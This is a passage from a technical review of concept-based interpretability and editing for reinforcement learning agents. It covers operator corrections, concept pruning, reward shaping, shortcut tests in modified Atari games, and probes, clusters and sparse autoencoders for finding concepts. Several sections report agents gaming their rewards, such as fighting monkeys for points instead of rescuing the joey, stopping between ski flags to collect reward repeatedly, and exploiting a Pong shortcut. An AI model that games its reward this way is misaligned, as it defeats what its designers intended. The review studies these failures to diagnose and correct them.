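The first assumption fails in the paper's own four-state loop. The concepts "divisible by 3" and "greater than 2" both have an abstraction error of 1.9, so the assumption implies they are equally valuable. But the agent averages 9.07 with "divisible by 3", while the best it can average with "greater than 2" is about 7.0 if it always takes the same action for the same concept value. With "greater than 2", it can't tell state 3 from state 4, so if it stays in state 3 to collect the reward, it also stays in state 4 and gets nothing.

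One of the paper's findings also conflicts with the second assumption. Raman and colleagues observe that DRS-log, the version that allows for prediction errors, can do worse after corrections because it chose its concepts to suit the original accuracies. The best set of concepts can therefore change as accuracy improves.

### Corrections on physical robots

The largest measured benefit comes from the tag game. At every step, a program replaced the defenders' wrong concept predictions with the true values. The table shows how often the defenders won.

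| Game | Strict bottleneck, uncorrected | Strict bottleneck, corrected | With residual, uncorrected | With residual, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 v 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulation, 3 v 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulation, 5 v 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Physical robots, 2 v 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

Zabounidis and colleagues report that only the rise from 25% to 95% is statistically significant. In simulation, the predictions were already good enough that correcting them made little difference.

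The physical robots moved and turned differently from the simulated ones, and the concept predictor was much less accurate on them. For the strict bottleneck, the error rate rose from 7% to 53% for the attackers' strategy and from 20% to 92% for which opponent to pursue, where guessing between two opponents would be wrong only about half the time. The typical error in an opponent's relative orientation was more than 100 degrees. Yet the defenders won 19 of 20 games when given the correct concept values, so the action selector still worked on the robots and the failure was mostly in the concept predictor.

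Some concepts mattered far more than others. Correcting only the opponents' orientation and position produced a win rate of 80%, while correcting everything except these two produced 20%, no better than making no corrections. Correcting everything except the attackers' strategy produced 60%, surprisingly lower than correcting orientation and position alone. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that correcting some concepts made the predictions of strategy worse. This is possible because corrections change the agent's actions, which leads it to situations where the predictor may be less accurate. But 60% and 80% are 12 and 16 wins in 20 games, a difference that could easily be chance.

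Correcting concepts didn't help the agents with a residual channel on the robots. Zabounidis and colleagues think the residual's unnamed numbers, which an operator can't correct, carried errors caused by the move from simulation. They expect corrections to become less effective as the residual grows, but they didn't test this. Missing concepts may explain the result equally well. The residual agents had no named concepts for orientation and position, and the strict bottleneck also failed to improve when those two stayed uncorrected.

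Unfamiliar inputs cause similar trouble for image classifiers that use information beyond their concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tested concept corrections on blurred and otherwise altered images. Of the methods designed to work with incomplete sets of concepts, only the paper's own, MixCEM, usually kept its accuracy near or above a reference level as the researchers made corrections.

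### Perfect correctors and recovered reward

In all three studies, the corrector was a program or simulation with access to the true values. For the robots, a motion-capture system tracked every position and orientation. If such a program were always available, the designer could connect it directly to the action selector and omit the concept predictor. People are slower and sometimes wrong, so these results are best read as an upper limit on what an operator could achieve. *Transferring Expert Cognitive Models to Social Robots via Agentic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows a person correcting concepts for a robot that helps run group discussions. In one example, changing a single concept from 5 to 0 stopped an unnecessary interruption, but the examples are selected and each covers a single decision. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*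 describes studies with people as the most pressing need for concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning.

The studies also measure success mainly by how much reward or how many wins the corrections recover. This is a sensible test of repair but a weaker test of control. True concept values can help an agent do what it learned in training. But if an operator wants the DoorKey agent to take a longer route around a wet patch of floor, and the agent has no concept for wet floor, correcting its other concepts won't produce that route.

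### Imposing a false value

Zabounidis and colleagues also imposed concept values whether or not they were true. When they fixed the concept for the attackers' strategy at "left" or "right" for the whole episode, the defenders moved to that side on average across 100 simulated episodes. When they fixed "opponent within tagging range" at true, the agents tried to tag far more often. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same opponent lowered their win rate. Forced concepts also changed what the StarCraft and Go agents did, but the tag-game results are better evidence of control because the defenders' movements matched the meaning of the imposed strategy.

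Setting a concept to a false value can make it conflict with related concepts. In DoorKey, one concept records whether the door is open, and another records whether the agent can move right. If the agent faces a closed door on its right, both are false. If an operator sets only "door open" to true, the concepts describe an open door that the agent can't move through. Correct concepts would not normally produce this combination, so the action selector may have had little or no training on it. An accurate correction can cause the same problem if the operator fixes only one of two related mistakes.

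Such combinations are easy to create because agents encounter few of the possible ones, as Raman and colleagues found in Pong. Training does not directly determine what the action selector does with combinations the agent has not encountered.

An operator can reduce the risk by editing related concepts together. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* automates this for image classifiers, using the correlations between concepts to adjust the others when a person corrects some of them. In an agent, these correlations depend on its policy. A DoorKey agent that always walks through the door as soon as it is open would rarely see an open door from a distance, so the method might treat that combination as unlikely even though it is possible.

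### Choosing when to step in

An operator who can make only a few corrections has to choose the concepts and the moments. Shin and colleagues studied the choice of concepts in image classification. For bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections when they chose concepts at random but only 12 when they started with the least certain predictions. Another of their rules estimates how much correcting concept $i$ would change the output:

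$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\,D_{KL}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is true, $\hat{y}$ is the output distribution, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the distribution would move if the concept became 0 or 1. *Measuring What Matters* uses a similar idea to decide whether to consult a person at all. It requests corrections only if the probability that they would change the predicted label is above 0.2.

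For an agent, $\hat{y}$ could be the probabilities of its actions. But a large change in the next action may matter little, as when the agent wastes two steps in DoorKey, while another change could decide the episode. A better measure of a one-step correction is the difference in action value:

$$\Delta = Q^{\pi}\big(s, f(\tilde{c})\big) - Q^{\pi}\big(s, f(\hat{c})\big)$$

If the correction doesn't change the action, $\Delta$ is zero. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's own, including its mistakes, because the agent will continue without help after the correction.

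In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to chess, with a program correcting people. They trained a model on 256 million positions to predict how players of a given strength move and how their games end. If the program may intervene once in a game, its best choice is the move and moment that most improve the expected result, given that the player will finish the game. This move can differ from a chess engine's choice, because the engine's move may lead to a position the player can't handle. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, the method significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players and matched the engine's advice for high-skill players.

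Correcting a concept to its true value can also make an agent perform worse, for the same reason. Suppose an agent can cross a narrow bridge or take a safe detour, and it wrongly predicts that the bridge is blocked. Correcting that prediction for one step sends the agent onto the bridge. If it tends to mispredict where the edge is, it might have done better on the detour. The operator would need to keep correcting its concepts until it had crossed.

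People appear to decide when to intervene by looking at an agent's recent progress rather than judging each action separately. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. The participants could take over the robot's actions but did not edit concepts. They stepped in when the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, although its actions at those moments were about as good as at other times. The participants' corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy.

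If operators correct concepts in the same way, they will let several misreadings pass before they react. That may be soon enough in DoorKey, where the agent can recover, but too late in Sokoban. The delay would also make an instant, error-free program a poor substitute for a person in experiments. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simple alternative that steps in with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another probability otherwise. Tests with this program ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real users.

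Other recent systems learn when to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module to step in when a robot keeps failing to make progress, and penalises each intervention so that the module doesn't step in constantly. *UniIntervene++* (2026) also chooses the type of help. Its scheduler can let the robot's policy continue, correct the robot's path, or run a coded plan, and it keeps the chosen option for several steps before choosing again.

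## Removing concepts and rewarding them

Correcting a concept while an agent acts doesn't change its policy, so the agent can soon make the same mistake again. For a lasting change, a designer can retrain the agent without some of its concepts, or with extra reward for certain concept values. Delfosse and colleagues tried both with SCoBots, their Atari agents that choose actions based on relations between objects.

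*Concept pruning* means deleting concepts before training so that the policy can't use them. In a SCoBot, a person can delete a whole object, a property such as colour, a type of relation such as speed, or a relation between two particular objects. Pruning also speeds up training because the program has fewer values to compute. In Kangaroo, training took about 6 hours instead of 21.

Removing concepts risks deleting information the agent needs. For Boxing, the researchers removed the objects' previous positions, speeds and velocities, and the guided agents did much worse than the unguided ones. The researchers don't explain the difference, but an agent with no information about motion would probably play worse.

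### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The unguided SCoBot played well, but its decision tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and used little information about the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a rule like this, which succeeds in training because of a regularity that isn't essential to the task.

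To test the explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing as before. SCoBots and ordinary deep agents both dropped to the level of random play. The deep agents' importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had looked sensible. They marked the ball and both paddles but didn't show how the agent used them.

The researchers then deleted the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and retrained the agents. The new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. They scored about the same as before in the normal game, so the shortcut had not lowered the score there, and no one could have detected it from the score. The new agents win with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching, but they can't aim away from the opponent because their inputs no longer include its position.

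Deleting only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because the neural network that SCoBots train first could have recomputed it from the paddles' positions.

### Rewards written in concepts

The second method, *concept-based reward shaping*, leaves the concepts in place and adds a reward computed from them:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, g$$

Here each $g$ is the value of a relation, and its weight $\alpha_g$ sets how strongly the agent is rewarded or penalised for it. In Pong, $g$ could be the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, with a weight of −1. The agent would lose 10 points at a distance of 10 pixels and 2 points at a distance of 2 pixels.

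Such a reward helps when the game's own reward is rare. To score in Pong, the agent usually has to hit the ball with one end of its paddle, and Delfosse and colleagues estimate that a random attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. A beginner needed about 2,230 steps on average to win a point. With a reward for staying level with the ball, it made a winning shot about every 820 steps. The researchers also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, though they could still see it.

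According to the manual for *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys also earns points, and *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) found that it brought 4.5 times the score of pursuing the rescue. Agents therefore tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Unlike the shortcut in Pong, which was a flaw in how the agent played, this behaviour was what the reward encouraged.

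Delfosse and colleagues added a reward that they describe as based on the distance to the joey, but the code in their appendix in effect specifies the route. It rewards moving right on some floors and left on the others, and gives a fifth as much per pixel for climbing. On the bottom floor, the agent gains 10 points for moving ten pixels to the right and loses 10 for moving back, so it can't gain points by pacing. Because the weight on horizontal movement changes sign from floor to floor, the reward is a small program rather than a sum with fixed weights.

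With this reward, the guided SCoBots completed the level every time, while the unguided ones and the deep agents did not. The reward may not be the only cause, because the researchers had also removed the eight actions that combine a punch with a movement, so the guided agents could punch only while standing still.

The game Skiing subtracts points at every step for the time taken but scores the pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so an agent can't easily tell which turns were good. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, presumably because it collected the reward again at each step it stayed there.

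Rewarding progress instead of position can avoid this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ scores each state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Standing still in a good position then earns nothing extra if $\Phi$ is never negative.

Delfosse and colleagues instead fixed the problem by adding a reward for downhill speed. The guided agents' average score was about 83% of the way from random play to the human score, though the researchers call the agents' scores human-level. Results varied considerably between runs.

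### Modified games as tests for shortcuts

Making the opponent invisible is one of many changes researchers now use to look for shortcuts. The source code of the original Atari games is not public, so *HackAtari* changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This shouldn't make the game harder, but it breaks the link between the opponent's height and the ball's.

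In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games. The table shows the scores of agents trained on the original games with three common algorithms, first in the original version and then in the modified one.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
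| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

The researchers also had about 130 people practise one game each for 10 to 15 minutes and then play the original and a modified version. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games, so most of the changes did not make the games harder for people.

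The scores have different explanations. In Pong, the drop suggests that the DQN and PPO agents relied on the opponent's position, while the IMPALA agent apparently did so much less. In Kangaroo, the change removed the monkeys that the agents had learned to punch for points. The earlier *HackAtari* study found that PPO agents scored 0 in this version even after training on it, whereas people averaged 12,200. The agents therefore scored 0 because of the goal they had learned and the difficulty of discovering the other one, not necessarily because a visual cue misled them.

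SCoBots had the smallest overall drop (20%) of any agent that Blüml and colleagues tested, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Agents that received objects instead of pixels were barely affected by changes of colour but still did much worse after most changes to the gameplay, so named concepts alone evidently do not prevent shortcuts.

How well an agent copes with changes to a game also depends on how its concepts describe the scene. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the positions of objects relative to the player instead of their positions on the screen. This is a form of pruning, because the agent no longer receives the player's absolute position. In modified games, the loss of performance fell from 30% to 4% for one type of network and from 62% to 7% for a simpler one. An agent that learned from pixels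 lost 7%, so the object-based agents were more fragile than the pixel-based one when they used screen positions. These figures use a different measure and set of games from the 2025 study. Relative positions would not have prevented the Pong shortcut, though, because the agent was using the height of the opponent's paddle relative to its own.

### Giving the same rewards to an opaque agent

The concept layer helped in the Pong case because the decision tree revealed a shortcut that the score and the importance maps had not, and the list of objects made the shortcut easy to remove. But someone who knows about a shortcut can also change the game in which an ordinary agent trains. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents that learned from pixels scored −12.6 against the lazy enemy after training on normal Pong, and 18.1 after training on the modified version. The study does not test whether the retrained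 agents still used the opponent's position in some other way.

The concept layer was less important in Kangaroo and Skiing. Anyone watching could see that the kangaroo was fighting instead of climbing, and the unguided agents' Skiing scores were plainly bad. The added rewards required object positions during training, but the policy did not need to use concepts. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues gave the SCoBots rewards to agents that learn from pixels and report that they reproduced the results, but they give no scores.

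*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write rewards from a short description of the game and a list of its object types. The model first writes functions for useful relations, such as whether the chicken in Freeway has collided with a car or reached the top of the screen. It then combines them into a reward function, with values scaled to between −1 and 1. A person can read and check the code before training starts.

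The researchers used these rewards to train PPO agents from pixels, without access to the game's score. The agents did about as well as agents trained on the real score in Freeway and Seaquest, but in Pong they improved without catching up. When the researchers skipped writing relations first, agents failed to learn Freeway and Seaquest. The Freeway code had a bug that kept it from identifying the chicken the agent controlled. The shorter procedure also skipped the scaling step, so the relations may not account for the whole difference.

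A language model can also write a reward for a goal that the game's own reward leaves out. Seaquest, for example, rewards shooting enemies but not rescuing divers. In *HackAtari*, a language model wrote a reward for rescues, and PPO agents learned to increase it.

These results don't show how well other people could guide an agent. In the SCoBots experiments, the researchers acted as the human expert. They knew the games, chose the concepts to delete and wrote the rewards, and they still needed a second attempt in Skiing. An operator working on a less familiar task might not recognise a shortcut in a decision tree, or might delete a concept the agent needs.

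### Retraining compared with correction

Pruning and reward shaping change the policy for every later episode, so nobody has to keep correcting the agent, but both require retraining. Hiding a concept from a trained agent without retraining it can make it fail, as hiding the opponent did in Pong, because the policy has not learned to act without that concept.

Retraining is becoming much faster, at least for Atari games. The guided SCoBots took an average of 7.5 hours to train on 20 million frames. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 games to run on graphics processors. A PPO agent can now complete 100 million steps on a single processor in under an hour from pixels, or in under 17 minutes from object positions. A designer could therefore find a shortcut, remove it and test the retrained agent on the same day.

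The new agent needs testing, since it may have learned a different shortcut. Agents trained in the rebuilt games still lost performance under most modifications, including simplifications, and agents in Kangaroo again preferred fighting. *JAXtari* also allows changes that *HackAtari* could not make, such as moving Kangaroo's ladders. Moving them would be a demanding test of the floor-by-floor reward, because the agent could then earn reward for walking away from the ladder it needs.

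Neither method lets an operator change the agent's behaviour for a single episode. An operator who wanted the kangaroo to rescue the joey in one game and fight monkeys in the next would need two separately trained policies, or one policy trained with the goal as an input.

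## Finding concepts without labelled training

Removing or rewarding a concept is possible only if someone has already described the task in concepts. Most agents learn without such a description, so a person who wants to edit one first has to find concepts inside its network. Researchers have four main ways of doing this, which differ in where a concept's name comes from:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the method produces | Where the name comes from |
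|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A concept and labelled examples | A classifier that reads the concept from activations | The researcher, in advance |
| Vector search | Lines of play the agent preferred and rejected | A direction in activation space | People who study example positions |
| Clusters and slots | The number of clusters or slots | A cluster number or slot value for each state | Inspection afterwards, if anyone names them |
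| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from many states | A large dictionary of directions | Inspection afterwards |

Only probes need concept labels, and they use them after the agent has finished training.

### Probes for known concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network must have arisen because they help to win. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. AlphaZero uses these outputs in a search procedure that looks several moves ahead, but the researchers studied the network without the search.

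The researchers used programs to label positions from 100,000 human games, and trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions. Some of the concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, are parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to score a position. The researchers wrote code to calculate another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

The network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations, $z$. For a numerical concept $c$, the probe's prediction is $w \cdot z + b$, and training looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

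$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\|w\|_1 + |b|\big)$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Penalising it sets most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the activations and has little capacity to compute the concept on its own. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the raw board and trained others to predict random numbers.

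They repeated this for every block and for many saved versions of the network, which showed when each concept became readable and at what depth. Many concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 of the million training steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Stockfish's overall score was almost unreadable at first, but by 64,000 steps a probe on the tenth block explained more than 75% of its variation. A second training run gave similar results.

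Some concepts became more readable from block to block. One was whether the opponent threatens checkmate, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's possible replies. Other concepts, including the overall level of threats, were most readable in an early block and then became less so. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The choice of layer therefore matters for editing such a concept, because the network may have already used the concept by a late block.

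A probe can fail to find a concept that the network represents. For example, a network might represent "the queen can be captured" separately for each square the queen could be on. A probe limited to a few activations would then cover the most common squares and miss the rest.

A probe can also find something slightly different from what its name describes. The worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish resolves such exchanges by searching further, so its scoring formula can ignore them, but AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them.

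As with any probe, high accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept, because the network may use a correlated quantity instead. Testing this by changing the board is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. If a queen is under attack but also shields its king, moving it to safety exposes the king to check, so the move changes both "the queen can be captured" and "the king is in check". Editing the activations instead may create a combination of concepts that the network never encounters in play. McGrath and colleagues did not try such edits and describe their evidence as correlational, not causal.

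### Searching for new concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ones in AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero compares many lines of play (sequences of moves and replies) during its search and selects one. They assumed that a concept explains this choice. For example, the selected line may make the player's pieces more active.

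Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those at step $t$ of a rejected line. The method looks for the smallest vector $v$ that separates the two lines at every step:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

A vector of zeros also satisfies these conditions, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1, there are three activations, and each line has two steps. The preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 1), and the rejected line gives (0, 5, 1) and then (1, 4, 2). The first activation is higher by 2 on the preferred line at both steps, so the smallest vector that meets the conditions is (0.5, 0, 0).

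If the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To reduce the chance of finding a meaningless vector, Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different depths. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.

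The search produces many vectors that represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The *teachability* filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers train it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and test it on the rest. If the concept is useful, this training should help the student more than the same amount of training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

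The *novelty* filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and extracted the main directions along which the activations varied. They then rebuilt each concept vector using different numbers of directions from each set, and kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error for every number tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes is harder to build from the network's activations on human games than from those on AlphaZero's games, but a chess player may still have had the idea.

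The output is an unnamed vector and a set of example positions. Schut and colleagues looked for links to known concepts and found, for instance, that one new concept was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They also gave four grandmasters example positions to study.

To check that their vectors could influence play, the researchers used known strategic themes, each with 100 puzzles. They moved the activations towards a theme's vector:

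$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $\beta$ the relative length of the added vector. The edited network solved more of the theme's puzzles, and the improvement was larger with vectors that had separated test positions more accurately. This is better evidence than a drop in performance, because the researchers specified the correct moves beforehand. But with the best setting, $\beta = 0.01$, the added vector is tiny, and the edit also shrinks the original activations by multiplying them by $1-\alpha$. Some of the effect could come from this shrinking, although that would not easily explain why more accurate vectors helped more. The test covered only single moves and known themes, not the newly discovered concepts.

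### Clusters of similar states

*Prism*, the study of agents that play Go, divides an agent's activations into groups without asking what the groups mean. The researcher first trained an ordinary agent on a small 7 × 7 board. Part of its network, the encoder, turns each position $o$ into a list of 128 numbers, $h(o)$. The *K-means* algorithm then places 64 centres among these lists, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats. The concept for a new position is the number of the nearest centre, $\mu_k$:

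$$c = \arg\min_k \|h(o) - \mu_k\|$$

Finally, a new policy learns to choose moves from this number alone.

Forcing a different cluster changed the move in 69.4% of trials. Since the policy has no other information about the board, this figure mainly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. It would be high for any clustering the policy had learned to use, whether or not a person could understand the clusters.

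The researcher also disabled clusters one at a time by making the agent play a random legal move whenever it was in that cluster. One cluster covered 15.4% of positions, and disabling it cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. The most common cluster covered 33.0% of positions, but disabling it cut the win rate only to 90.6%. Some clusters therefore matter more than others, but the test does not show why. Random moves could be disastrous in one group of positions and harmless in another even if neither group matched a concept a person would recognise. *Prism* describes 51.8% as close to random play, but an agent that always played at random won only 3.5% of its games.

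Winning also required very little information about the board. A second agent's encoder put every position it encountered into the same cluster, so the agent's policy had one fixed preference, yet the agent won 98% of its games against the same opponent. A high win rate in this setting is therefore poor evidence that the clusters describe strategy.

The clusters also depend on the random starting points K-means uses. When the researcher ran it again from different ones, the agreement between the groupings was only 0.214, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. The groupings shared some broad structure, but a name that fits cluster 16 in one run might not fit any single cluster in the next.

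The method failed in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Two frames can look almost identical even when the ball is moving left in one and right in the other. If both fall into the same cluster, the policy lacks the information to choose which way to move the paddle.

### Learned slots in a team of agents

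*Escaping Local Views* lets its StarCraft agents form concepts while they learn to fight. Each agent has 16 slots. For each slot, the network computes one list of 16 numbers for "present", $c^+$, another for "absent", $c^-$, and a probability $p$ that the concept is present. It then mixes the two lists:

$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

The agents' action values depend on these mixtures. An additional loss trains a decoder to reconstruct each agent's observation from its slots, so the slots have to retain information about what the agent can see.

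To name the slots after training, the researchers measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the third enemy or the agent's own state. They then paired each part with a different slot to maximize the total strength. This procedure gives every part a slot, even if the best available match is weak. It named 11 of the 16 slots.

One slot name, "enemy 1", has some further support. In one agent, the slot's activity during a battle fell as that enemy moved away, rose when it came back, and dropped sharply when it died.

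The table gives the win rate for each slot when the researchers fixed its $p$ at 0 or 1, in ten battles between three allied units and five enemies. Without this change, the agents won every battle.

| Name of slot | Win rate, slot forced off | Win rate, slot forced on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
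| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A difference of 0.10 is a single battle, so the smaller effects could be chance. The largest ones are too big for that.

The names do little to explain the results. All five enemies are units of the same type, yet forcing off their slots gave win rates ranging from 0.00 to 0.70. The enemies may have played different roles in the battle, or the slots may carry information not reflected in their names. Some names also don't describe anything that could be on or off. "The door is open" can be true or false, but it is unclear what an operator would be telling an agent by setting "movement direction" to 1.

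An operator who fixes $p$ controls which of the two lists, $c^+$ or $c^-$, the agent uses, but not what that list contains. The network recalculates both lists at every step from what the agent has seen and done, so a slot that is always "on" can still carry changing information.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One quantity can also be spread over many neurons, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of a robot's gripper action. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons, with each feature represented as a direction in activation space and only a few features active at a time.

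A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. In the standard form that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, an encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature values $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

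ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature, so it can serve as a concept vector. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises large feature values, which keeps most features at zero.

Suppose there are two activations and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (3, 4) by giving the first two features the values 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. It could also give the third feature a value of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower with the single feature, which is useful if the network represents something in that direction.

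*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a policy for the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees nine coloured shapes and has to put each one into one of four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the game accepts or rejects every move. The two possible rules disagree about every shape. For example, circles belong in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent can therefore discover the rule from the game's response to a single move.

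Tan and colleagues trained a policy on example games and then by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations, adding a third term to the loss that penalised errors in predicting the policy's action scores from the autoencoder's features. They then checked which features matched the shape or bucket the agent had chosen.

A feature counted as a match for a concept if that concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions that activated the feature. For shapes, at least one matching feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions where the concept was present. For buckets, the figure was 100%. But the combined features produced many false alarms. When any of the features for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time.

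Some individual features were easy to describe. One was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent testing one of the two rules. This is plausible, but they did not edit any features to check it. They could activate this feature at the start of an episode and see whether the agent tries a circle in bucket 1. Finding features for the agent's chosen action is also less surprising because the loss explicitly rewards features that predict that action.

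A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, and all four found mostly the common ones. If the same happens with agents, sparse autoencoders could miss concepts for rare but important situations, such as a Sokoban box that is about to get stuck.

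Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders on tests of how interpretable the features were (0.87 against 0.90) and how well researchers could use them to edit the model (0.73 against 0.72). A feature that seems easy to name is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network uses.

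### From breaking behaviour to predicting it

Disabling a cluster or a slot can show that an agent depends on it, but people can break an agent without understanding any of its concepts. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained game-playing agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting values. In some Pong agents, only one to three of the 64 neurons in the next layer were active. Removing the active neurons reduced agents to random play in Pong and three other games, although nobody had named the neurons.

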